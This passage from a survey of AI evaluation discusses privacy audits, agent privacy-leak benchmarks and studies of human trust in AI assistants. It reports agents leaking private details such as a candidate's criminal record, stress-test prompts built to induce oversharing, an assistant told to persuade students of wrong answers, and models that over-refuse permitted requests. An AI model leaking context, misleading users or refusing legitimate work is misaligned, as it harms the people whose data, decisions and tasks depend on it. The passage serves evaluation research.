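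The available corrections reduce the first problem but depend on overlap, which is hard to arrange without knowing what data the developer used. CheckMIABench's method cannot be applied to models such as Llama and Qwen, because their developers have not published the training data, saved copies and training order it requires. Some companies also hide the word probabilities that many attacks rely on. Cebere and colleagues call the result an "accountability gap", because outsiders have to trust the companies whose claims they want to check.

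Developers could close much of this gap with little effort. Wang and colleagues recommend that they remove duplicates from all their data before splitting it at random into training and held-out sets. An auditor with samples from both sets would then have matched non-members and would not need to correct for differences between the sets. For audits that still need a correction, Cebere and colleagues suggest publishing the classifier behind it. A critic who builds a better classifier can then show that the correction was too small.

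Even with access to a held-out set, an auditor would have to place some trust in the developer. A developer who knew which records the auditor planned to use as non-members could add them to the training data. The model would then respond similarly to the members and the supposed non-members, and the auditor would find little leakage however much the model had memorised. Someone independent would need to choose the held-out records, or at least check that the developer had left them out.

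## Tests of privacy when a model is in use

A model that has memorised nothing can still cause a privacy problem. Suppose someone gives an AI assistant access to their email and calendar, and asks it to tell a colleague that they will miss Thursday's meeting. If the assistant adds that they have an appointment at a fertility clinic, it has revealed private information that it has just read. Membership inference cannot detect this, because the appointment was never in the training data. Other tests can, but their designers first have to decide what counts as a failure, because the same sentence would be fine in a message to the person's partner.

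### Five kinds of privacy incident

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) divide privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds. They also counted how many papers address each kind, out of 1,322 on AI privacy published at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and security between 2016 and 2025.

| Kind of incident | Example | Share of papers |
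|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model repeats a phone number from its training data | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | Hackers steal stored chats, or a provider uses them in ways that users did not knowingly accept | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An assistant puts a detail from someone's email in a message to the wrong person | 2.0% |
| Indirect attribute inference | Someone uses a model to work out where a stranger lives from an ordinary photo | 5.8% |
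| Direct attribute aggregation | Someone tells a search agent to gather scattered public details about a person | 0.2% |

Training data leakage and direct chat leakage account for 92% of the papers, and the other three kinds account for the rest. Research on training data leakage includes membership inference and differential privacy. Research on direct chat leakage mostly covers cryptography and ways to train or run a model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

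GPT-4.1 selected and sorted the papers. To check the sorting, the researchers labelled 50 papers themselves and found that GPT-4.1 had sorted 96% of them correctly. That is good overall, but a sample of 50 would contain about one paper on context leakage and probably none on aggregation. A 4% error rate across the whole collection would also mean about 53 misplaced papers, while the two smallest categories contain only about 29 between them. The exact figures for those categories are therefore unreliable, although labelling errors could not explain the overall imbalance of 92% to 8%.

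The count shows what researchers at these conferences worked on, but not which incidents do the most harm. It also starts in 2016, years before any chatbot could read a user's email, so older topics had more time to accumulate papers. The three neglected kinds account for 4.4% of the papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language technology conferences. Most of the agent benchmarks described below appeared in 2026, after the count ended.

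Direct chat leakage depends on the company's practices, which a model's scores do not reflect. In September 2025, for example, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one of Claude's answers allowed Anthropic to keep the conversation for up to ten years.

### The same fact in different settings

Most tests of context leakage use contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence".

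Suppose that Maria has epilepsy. In each row below, Maria is the subject and her diagnosis is the information.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Does it fit the usual norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Her doctor | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Her doctor | A neurologist | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Her doctor | Her employer | Without her consent | No |
| Maria | Her employer | In confidence, to arrange safer shifts | Yes |
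| Her employer | Her colleagues | To explain the new shifts | No |

A test that treated every mention of a diagnosis as a leak would be wrong about three of these five flows. Knowing the recipient is not enough to identify a leak, because Maria's employer may hear the news from her but not from her doctor. A test designer who follows the theory has to specify all five elements in every case and justify the last column.

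### Refusal as a stand-in for privacy

Many evaluation suites instead measure how often a model refuses to answer privacy-related questions, as TrustLLM does in its database-manager task. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a suite for financial uses of language models, does the same with 3,000 questions. Each question comes with invented personal details, such as bank account and Social Security numbers, and asks for one of them. A third of the questions include an instruction to protect privacy, a third include a hint, and a third include neither.

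Of the 11 models, OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often, and the three models specialised for finance hardly ever refused. The hint led to more refusals than the explicit instruction did. But refusal is the right answer to every question in the set, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect score. A bank's assistant also has to answer customers who ask for their own account numbers.

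Attaching an image to a request can also make a model less likely to refuse to reveal private information. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of people's passwords, told them the passwords were private, and then asked for one. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that accepts images, refused 51% of the time when it received only text, 26% with an unrelated image attached, and 1.5% with a related image. Training a model on examples of refusal raised its privacy scores, but the model then often began answers with "I'm sorry" even to harmless requests.

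The larger problem is that a refusal test always includes a request for the secret. In ordinary use, someone asks for a meeting summary or a status update, and the secret is somewhere in the material the model reads to write it, so there is no improper request to refuse. A model could refuse all 3,000 FinTrust questions and still put a client's account number in a summary for the wrong department.

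### From short stories to working agents

Two early benchmarks found that models share private information when they shouldn't. ConfAIde, from 2023, used invented scenarios to test whether models could judge what was appropriate to share. Mireshghallah and Li report that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. PrivacyLens, from 2024, turned privacy norms into short stories and then into records of an agent at work. Models answered questions about sharing the information and also took the agent's next step. Models that recognised a norm when questioned often broke it when they acted.

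Later benchmarks let the agent do the whole task. AgentDAM, from 2025, tests whether agents that browse the web use private information unnecessarily. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that AgentDAM puts the sensitive data in the instructions and counts any use of them as a leak, whoever receives them. This method makes scoring easy but leaves out most of contextual integrity. *CI-Work* (2026) tests office agents with material that mixes details the recipient needs with sensitive ones. The share of cases with a violation ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3.

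Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each scenario lists items that the agent's message must include and items that it must leave out. On average, agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios, mainly by picking up private items next to the relevant ones, sending everything in response to a vague request, or ignoring who the recipient was.

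In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and message Nora, a colleague who wanted a status update, "with the remaining". The agent sent her all 12 unfinished items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a serious leak. Many people would agree that Nora did not need to know about the vet, but the agent did more or less what the user had asked.

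*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. It has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and WhatsApp, and includes 2,771 protected personal details. It tests 12 agents, built from eight models and four frameworks (the software that lets a model use tools). The table shows six of these agents.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
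|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All six agents completed nearly every task, so a buyer who looked only at completion would see little difference between them. Leakage depended on the framework as well as the model. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, so a privacy score for a model alone may not hold for a product built on it.

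The repeated runs show that chance plays a limited part in whether a model leaks. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak on each run, five runs would produce at least one leak in 1 − 0.675⁵, or 86%, of tasks. The actual figure for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was 46%, so it tended to leak on the same tasks repeatedly.

Agents protected details that look secret much better than details that are private only in context. On average they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of Social Security numbers, compared with 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Refusal tests such as FinTrust mostly use the kinds of detail that agents protect best.

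Guo and colleagues describe one leak in which a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email an engineering manager about the candidates for a job. The agent reads a shared document and an email thread, which include a note that one candidate has disclosed a minor criminal record from 2017. The manager may see the candidates' qualifications and interview stage but not their background checks, yet GPT-6 Astra includes the note in the email.

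The wording of the request made this more likely. The original version asked for a short summary, while the stress-test version asked for a complete email that used the source's wording for any "candidate-specific context that affects where someone stands". A pending background check arguably affects where a candidate stands, so a human assistant might have made the same mistake. The researchers used ten such techniques to lead agents to overshare without asking for anything private.

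They also ran every task on another agent first and kept only those on which it leaked. Goel and Gurevych searched for difficult scenarios in a similar way. This kind of selection raises the measured leak rate. If an agent leaks on 50 of 1,000 ordinary tasks and researchers keep only those 50, it will probably leak on nearly all of the benchmark, although its rate in ordinary use is 5%. Goel and Gurevych therefore advise readers to use their figures to compare agents, not to estimate how often agents leak in practice.

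### What an assistant remembers

An assistant with long-term memory can reveal something the user told it months ago and has forgotten mentioning. *ForgetMeNot* (2026) tests this on commercial products, using invented people with up to 83 kinds of personal detail taken from the definition of personal information in California's privacy law. The products stored many kinds of detail, including health and family. In a trial where Google's Gemini could send emails, the leakage rate to an outside recipient was 31.9%. This trial was a proof of concept on one product, so it does not show how other assistants compare.

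Memory also raises the question of consent, one of the terms of a flow. The benchmark in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) records whether each task needs the user's preferences, exact private details or both, and whether the user has agreed to the use of the private details. An assistant can lose marks for using a passport number without permission, but not for using it in a booking that the user approved. *HEAMS* (2026) also tests the user's control by asking the same questions before and after the user requests a deletion, to check that the information is gone.

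Other tests check for leaks that a single exchange would not produce. In *Loose Lips* (2026), agents with private memories talk to each other in conversations of varying length. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for risks that arise across separate sessions. These tests are more realistic because a working assistant handles a series of related tasks. *PrivacyFlow* notes that earlier benchmarks with live applications cover only one task at a time.

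### Details that nobody disclosed

Language models can also infer someone's unstated location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, and can often tell where a photo was taken. In April 2025, people uploaded pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often named the place correctly. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Privacy* that attackers could use such inferences to identify the people behind anonymous posts with far less effort than before.

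To test this ability, researchers need text or images from people whose details they already know. They remove direct statements of a detail, ask the model to infer it, and count the correct answers. As with membership inference, they need to compare the score with a baseline, such as the share a model would get right by always giving the most common answer.

The leak tests above would miss this problem, because they place a known detail in the agent's files or memory and then look for it in the output, whereas here the model produces the detail by inference. The wrongdoer is also different, since the user is the one invading someone's privacy, and the victim may never have used the model. Refusal is a more sensible measure here than it is for an office assistant, but it is still imperfect, because the same question about a photo could come from a stalker or from someone trying to remember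 a holiday.

A model can aggregate personal facts without inferring any of them. Mireshghallah and Li report that ChatGPT's research agent found the name of a person's cat in a hidden comment in a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions. Each fact collected this way may already be public, so a test that checks facts one by one would find nothing wrong.

### The cost of withholding everything

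An assistant that sends blank emails leaks nothing, but it is also useless. *CI-Work* found a milder trade-off, in which agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a correlation of about 0.4. Recent benchmarks therefore measure usefulness alongside privacy, but they combine the two in different ways.

Goel and Gurevych divide the leakage rate L by the share of scenarios that the agent attempted, where R is the share it refused:

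engaged leakage = L / (1 − R)

Engaged leakage, the share of scenarios a model leaked in among those it did not refuse, was 32.4% for GPT-5.4 (0.188 / 0.581) and 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap is smaller across all scenarios, at 18.8% and 13.7%, because GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 only 1.7%. Engaged leakage accounts for refusals, but an agent could still do well on it by sending messages that leave out most of what the recipient needs.

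*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) closes that loophole by counting omissions too. It calls a response clean if the response leaks nothing sensitive and omits nothing the task requires. The table gives results for 200 scenarios in which models received no special instruction about privacy.

| Model | Responses that leak | Responses that omit something needed | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
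| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 36.8% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini leaked less often than Claude Opus 4.7, but gave fewer clean responses because it left out so much. *HEAMS* uses a similar measure, the share of tasks in which the assistant is helpful and discloses nothing it should not. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) also found that scoring success and privacy together changed the models' ranking. Its test apps record everything an agent types. The most persistent fault was filling in optional personal fields the task did not require.

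The trade-off depends on the remedy. Goel and Gurevych instructed three models to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything. Average engaged leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of scenarios in which the agent included everything required rose from 63% to 86%. They also used a separate model to remove sensitive details from each finished message. This cut overall leakage from 38% to 10%, but the share of messages with everything required fell from 63% to 23%, because the filter had no information about what the task was. A refusal test would not distinguish between these two remedies.

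### Whose norms the tests use

Every leakage score depends on someone's judgement of what is appropriate, and people differ. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to judge pairs of agents' responses. Two people who judged the same response agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked information and 76% of the time on whether it omitted something needed. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions.

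The gap is mostly arithmetic. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people marking that share at random would agree 0.165² + 0.835², or about 72%, of the time. Real agreement of 75.8% is barely better:

(0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) ≈ 0.12

The annotators also saw only the two responses, not the files behind them, so they could easily miss something that both responses left out.

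Language models' judgements about leaks also differ. When four models judged the same responses, their average agreement beyond chance was 0.47. It rose to 0.71 when the models were also given what human annotators had written about other responses to the same task. However, this method requires new human judgements for every task.

Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge each detail while playing three characters: one who distrusts organisations with personal data, one who accepts necessary sharing, and one who seldom worries. A detail counted as protected only if all three objected to sharing it in every one of three trials. Another check compared each case with the text of a privacy law. If even the unworried character objects, most people probably would too. But this method excludes disputed cases, where an assistant often most needs guidance, and the characters' judgements are one model's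 simulation of how people think.

A human annotator checked 50 of the tasks and agreed with 94% of the "protected" labels. In the exceptions, the annotator thought that hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences, because this would help them give better service. Agents also leaked personal preferences more than any other kind of detail, so a few of those "leaks" may be reasonable disclosures.

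None of these benchmarks measures how norms differ between cultures. Guo and colleagues took their norms from the EU's data protection regulation and six US statutes. Goel and Gurevych recommend that users of their scenarios adapt the norms to the people concerned. For example, an employer in a country where colleagues routinely discuss salaries would need to change what counts as a leak.

The users in these tests are also invented. Tamber and colleagues explain that collecting and publishing real private exchanges would itself violate people's privacy. But invented inboxes can be unrealistic in ways that affect the results, and the results can differ from one set of inboxes to another. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Goel and Gurevych's scenarios (14% compared with 46%), but slightly more often in Tamber and colleagues' scenarios (34% compared with 29%). A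 company choosing between the two models would need to test them on tasks like its own, with its own staff and customers deciding what counts as a leak.

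## Studies of how different people come to trust an AI system

Unlike a benchmark score, trust in a model depends on who relies on it, what they use it for, and what they could lose if it is wrong. Most of the tools and benchmarks described so far do not involve the people who rely on these models.

### What makes trust warranted

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, say that a person trusts an AI model if they believe it will keep to a "contract" and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is any behaviour that someone expects of the model, such as predicting accurately or not discriminating by race. Trust requires risk, which is absent when someone already knows the answer and so loses nothing if the model gets it wrong.

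In credit scoring, for example, a loan officer who relies on a model risks approving someone who will default, while an applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or charged a higher interest rate on it. Because their stakes differ, one could reasonably trust the model while the other does not, even though its accuracy figure is the same for both.

Trust can also change while a model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model judges 50 of 100 loan applicants correctly, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then shows that it judged 45 of the 50 salaried applicants correctly but only five of the 50 self-employed ones. Its accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer now knows when to rely on it.

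Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Accurate models often have polished interfaces, because a well-funded developer is likely to produce both. But if people trust a model because of its interface, their trust is unwarranted even if the model is accurate, since making the model's predictions worse would not change their trust.

This definition suggests an experiment in which the researcher measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it is warranted.

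An ordinary accuracy test provides evidence of trustworthiness but does not measure trust, because nobody in the test is at risk. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust either. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets that researchers often use to study explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for trust to be a meaningful question.

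### Questionnaires, choices and logs

De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a questionnaire that covers both reasoned and emotional trust, and validated it on 1,000 people in the United States. As part of the validation, they checked whether scores related to other traits in plausible ways. Trust was higher among people who were more extraverted, open to experience and mentally flexible, and lower among people who were more neurotic. People who had never used a language model trusted these models less than users did.

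*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) describes a similar scale and a check of whether its emotional part measures something existing trust scales miss. These checks can show that a questionnaire measures an attitude consistently, but they do not test whether the AI system deserves that attitude.

Survey answers sometimes suggest that people trust a system for the wrong reason. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students rated ChatGPT 3.8 out of 5 for expertise and 4.0 for ease of use. Perceived expertise and risk were the strongest predictors of overall trust, but ease of use also predicted it. For a student who wants accurate answers, trust based on ease of use is unwarranted.

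Researchers can also use questionnaires to ask people how they would react. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey of 299 US users about a benchmark's rules for how a model should treat its sources. For each rule, the users rated whether they would lose trust in a model that broke it and whether they would use the model less. The paper treats the answers as a sign that the benchmark is relevant to real behaviour, but people are often poor at predicting what they will do.

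Experiments on decisions measure behaviour directly. In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees the AI system's advice, and can then change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies used this two-step design.

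Usage data come from real life but are harder to interpret. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation logs record what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. A user who writes "thanks" and leaves may have followed the advice or ignored it. Physiological measures, such as heart rate and eye movements, can indicate stress or attention, but they are also hard to interpret. A user may look at an answer for a long time because they doubt it or because it is badly written.

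### A worked example of reliance

Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. A user follows 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones.

Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the user rejects: 4 / 80 = 5%.

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the user follows: 14 / 20 = 70%.

The user follows the advice in 90 cases out of 100. A company that tracked only this figure might be pleased, because it would not see that the user accepts most of the system's mistakes. The user's final answer is right in 76 + 6 = 82 cases, only two more than if they had followed the advice every time.

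The two rates still don't account for what the user would have done alone. Suppose the user gave the following answers before seeing the advice.

| Advice | User's first answer | Cases | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Right in all 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Right in 26, wrong in 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Right in 6, wrong in 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

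In ten of the 14 cases that count as over-reliance, the user had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the advice. After seeing it, users switched from a right answer to a wrong one only four times, and from a wrong answer to the right one 26 times. Some researchers therefore count only the cases in which the advice differs from the user's first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of their mistakes that users correct when the advice is right, here 26 / 30, or 87%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that users keep when the advice is wrong, here 6 / 10, or 60%.

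These measures are also incomplete because they ignore the ten cases in which the advice confirmed the user's mistake, although a better system might have prompted the user to reconsider. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the simpler view of reliance, ten used the relative measures and two used another approach, which makes the results hard to compare.

All these measures require a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may not have one. For example, researchers can't calculate an over-reliance rate for advice on whether to forgive a friend.

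### Whether people rely on what they say they trust

People's stated trust in an AI system is related to how much they rely on it, but not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' trust ratings and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation (0.425²). Participants who trusted the system less used the underlying evidence more. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

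General attitudes are a weaker guide to trust in a particular system. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports that people's general trust in AI was only weakly associated with their trust in its financial advice, with a coefficient of 0.20. The coefficient fell to 0.05 once the analysis included their judgements of the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that a general tendency to trust does not predict reliance. In the experiment it describes, users instead report how much they trust the assistant after each decision.

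*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth and its use of context between groups. In each group, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to the assistant. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted reliance.

People may rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI although they doubted its competence. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. A trust questionnaire and a log of whom the students consulted would therefore have ranked the AI and the experts in opposite orders.

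The most detailed recent experiments are by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first of the four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each of these conversations, the students answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

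In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer, and it was correct for about half the students. Afterwards, the students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students it persuaded in the fifth | Students' rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
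| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

The assistants came in the same order whether ranked by students' ratings or by students' behaviour, so stated trust was informative. But most students adopted the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, and they later rated that assistant as unreliable. Across all three groups, students answered the fifth question correctly 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

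Several features of the design probably raised the 61%. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, so they might have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%. The students also rated the assistant after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some may have trusted it more during the conversation than their rating suggests. And they apparently lost nothing by being wrong, so it is doubtful that the experiment measured trust at all as Jacovi and colleagues define it.

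The experiments still resemble the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because the researchers varied the assistant's accuracy and observed how people responded. When participants learned the right answers, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Much of their trust was therefore warranted. When participants didn't learn the right answers, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that an assistant's record made no difference without this feedback.

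Outside a laboratory, people often get no such feedback, or get it too late. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot may wait years to learn whether it was good, and even then luck and the economy will have affected the outcome.

### Measured and perceived trustworthiness

People can judge a system's record quite well when they see the right answers. The students in the first experiment rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the assistant had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 for the assistant that had always been right, 4.6 for the one that had been right half the time, and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong.

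Judging an assistant's next answer is harder than judging its record. In the fifth conversation, the assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer with 24 of the students. They had judged its record correctly, but it still persuaded 96% of them. Students were also poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. They thought the consistently wrong one was about as likely to be making honest errors as to be following instructions to mislead them.

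How trustworthy a system seems can also depend on things that don't affect its quality. Jacovi and colleagues mention a medical case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, experiments have found that citations can increase trust in an answer even when the sources give it little support.

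Explanations seem to have only a small effect on trust, although developers often hope they will build it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust. An average over good and faulty models could be low even if every explanation was good, because a good explanation of a faulty model should reduce trust in it.

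A high benchmark score may therefore have little effect on what users do. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied users' perceptions of AI-assisted diagnosis. A paper on educational AI, discussed below, cites it as evidence that measured and perceived trustworthiness can differ.

### Whose trust researchers study

Most research on reliance on AI has studied people with little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or paid online workers as participants, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI system. The results may not apply to a nurse who is responsible for real patients.

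In *Exploring trustworthy artificial intelligence and its stakeholders*, Hussain, Koutsikouri and Ljungberg (2025) searched for papers on the subject and selected 20 from 896 records. They say that researchers have done too little to evaluate how existing frameworks serve the needs of different stakeholders. Their list of stakeholders includes designers, engineers, managers, funders, regulators, auditors and users, but it does not separately name people who are affected by a system they don't use, such as loan applicants.

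Direct comparisons of what each group wants evidence of are therefore hard to find. The groups' stakes in the lender's model suggest that they might differ in the following ways.

| Party | What it stands to lose | Evidence that would matter to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Customers, if the model performs badly | Accuracy on recent applications, and on unusual ones |
| Loan officer | Money, through loans that people do not repay | Which kinds of case the model gets wrong |
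| Regulator | Public confidence, if lenders discriminate unlawfully | Effects of group membership on decisions, and records that an inspector can check |
| Applicant | A loan they deserve, or control of their personal data | Reasons for a refusal, how often appeals succeed, and who receives their data |

A standard benchmark suite covers much of the table's first row and little of its last. The table is only a starting point, because applicants might give different answers if asked.

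### Metrics co-designed with learning engineers

*Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, August 2026) describes one of the most thorough attempts to adapt trust metrics to a particular use. The researchers worked for a year with learning engineers, the data scientists who build educational software. The engineers were developing a digital textbook in which students summarise what they have read. If a summary is too weak, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3 discusses the text with the student and suggests how to revise the summary.

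The team began with 27 measures, including 18 from TrustLLM's six tested dimensions. Over several sessions, three engineers removed, changed and added measures until they had 20, in five groups.

| Metric | What it checks | Number of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether the textbook supports the chatbot's claims | 2 |
| Diplomacy | Whether the chatbot agrees with students' unsupported claims or takes up their opinions | 3 |
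| Disposition | Whether the chatbot stays on topic and gives specific, useful feedback | 5 |
| Learning methods | Whether the reply follows teaching principles, such as guiding students instead of giving them the answer | 5 |
| Response quality | Readability, confidence and similar features of the conversation | 5 |

The engineers gave sensible reasons for dropping TrustLLM's measures of privacy, safety and robustness. They wanted to improve the wording of the model's instructions, and privacy and robustness depend more on the choice of model. The students were adults, and the engineers already protected the students' data by using small models that they could run themselves. But the software that calculated the new measures used OpenAI's GPT-5 to extract claims from the chatbot's replies and students' messages. None of the 20 measures assesses this new flow of information.

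Other measures changed meaning. The stereotype measure became a check for replies that match the textbook but not what the student said. Even a true claim counts as a "hallucination" if the assigned passage neither supports nor contradicts it. A student might enjoy an extra example from outside the chapter and not see it as a fault.

To test the metrics, 12 learning engineers compared pairs of replies to 30 real student conversations. The replies came from five different prompts, and the engineers saw the metrics for half of the pairs. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.40 without the metrics and 0.49 with them. Both figures are below 0.67, a common minimum for reliable judgements.

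People who see the same red mark beside a reply may agree because of the mark, whether or not it is right, so greater agreement does not mean better judgement. Coscia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the accuracy of these measures in education.

The prompt that won overall also had the most violations. Without the metrics, the engineers chose its replies 50 times, compared with 38 for the prompt with the fewest violations. With the metrics visible, they chose each prompt's replies 43 times. The engineers also seemed to prefer replies with fewer violations when they could see the metrics, but the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the difference is not significant by the paper's rule. The median time per decision was longer with the metrics (80 seconds) than without them (63 seconds), although the paper says the metrics made decisions more efficient.

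The interviews help explain these results. Several engineers put the official judging criteria ahead of the metrics, and some ignored unfamiliar measures. One lost trust in the measure of Socratic teaching after disagreeing with how it worked. The metrics were most useful as a checklist, and another engineer said the metrics helped them notice things that were easy to miss at first.

The study shows that experts can adapt a general suite to their own setting, and that doing so changes what they notice. It provides much less evidence about the trust of students or teachers, because none helped choose the metrics or judge the replies. The researchers used real students' conversations but excluded six in which the student made little effort or was hostile. Those students may have trusted the chatbot least.

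### When an average hides one party

Suppose a developer, a lender's staff and a group of applicants each rate a system from 0 to 1, and give it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.7

If the pass mark is 0.7, the system passes even though the applicants' rating is less than half that. If the developer and staff both raised their ratings to 1, the system would still pass even if the applicants' rating fell to 0.1.

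Evaluators can deal with this in several ways, each of which depends on assumptions.

| Remedy | Result for this system | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | Three ratings and no overall verdict | Someone with authority will read all three and act on the low one |
| A minimum for each party | Fails, because 0.3 is below 0.7 | A rating means the same thing to each party, and any party may block the system |
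| Weighting | Passes only if the applicants have no more than a third of the weight | Someone can justify the weights, and one party's satisfaction can make up for another's harm |
| Deliberation | Depends on what the parties learn and agree | Everyone has enough information, time and influence to affect the outcome |

Weighting produces a precise-looking result, but people can still dispute the weights. If the applicants had half the weight, the result would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the system would fail. The lender could then argue that the applicants should have only a third of the weight, and the ratings could not show who was right.

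An evaluation can also give some qualities more weight than others without anyone noticing. Coscia and colleagues identified the "most trustworthy" prompt by counting violations across all 20 measures, with each measure counting equally. Only two measures concern truthfulness, so it had a tenth of the weight, while response quality had a quarter. Yet the engineers thought that some measures mattered more than others. Coscia and colleagues suggest letting experts set their own weights, but warn that too much control could lead experts to overlook violations.

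A minimum for each party protects the applicants better, but it can give too much power to a small or unrepresentative group. It can also hide differences within a group. An average of 0.3 could mean that every applicant is fairly unhappy, or that a third of them give the system 0.9 and the rest give it 0. If those who give it 0 all come from one district, the applicants' average hides their low scores, just as an average for all three parties can hide the applicants' low scores.

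Deliberation can reveal why a rating is low. The applicants may know about a real problem, such as appeals that nobody answers, or they may have heard a false rumour about the system. The rating alone doesn't show which is true, and the two cases call for different responses. But a few applicants are unlikely to be on an equal footing in a meeting with a bank's lawyers.

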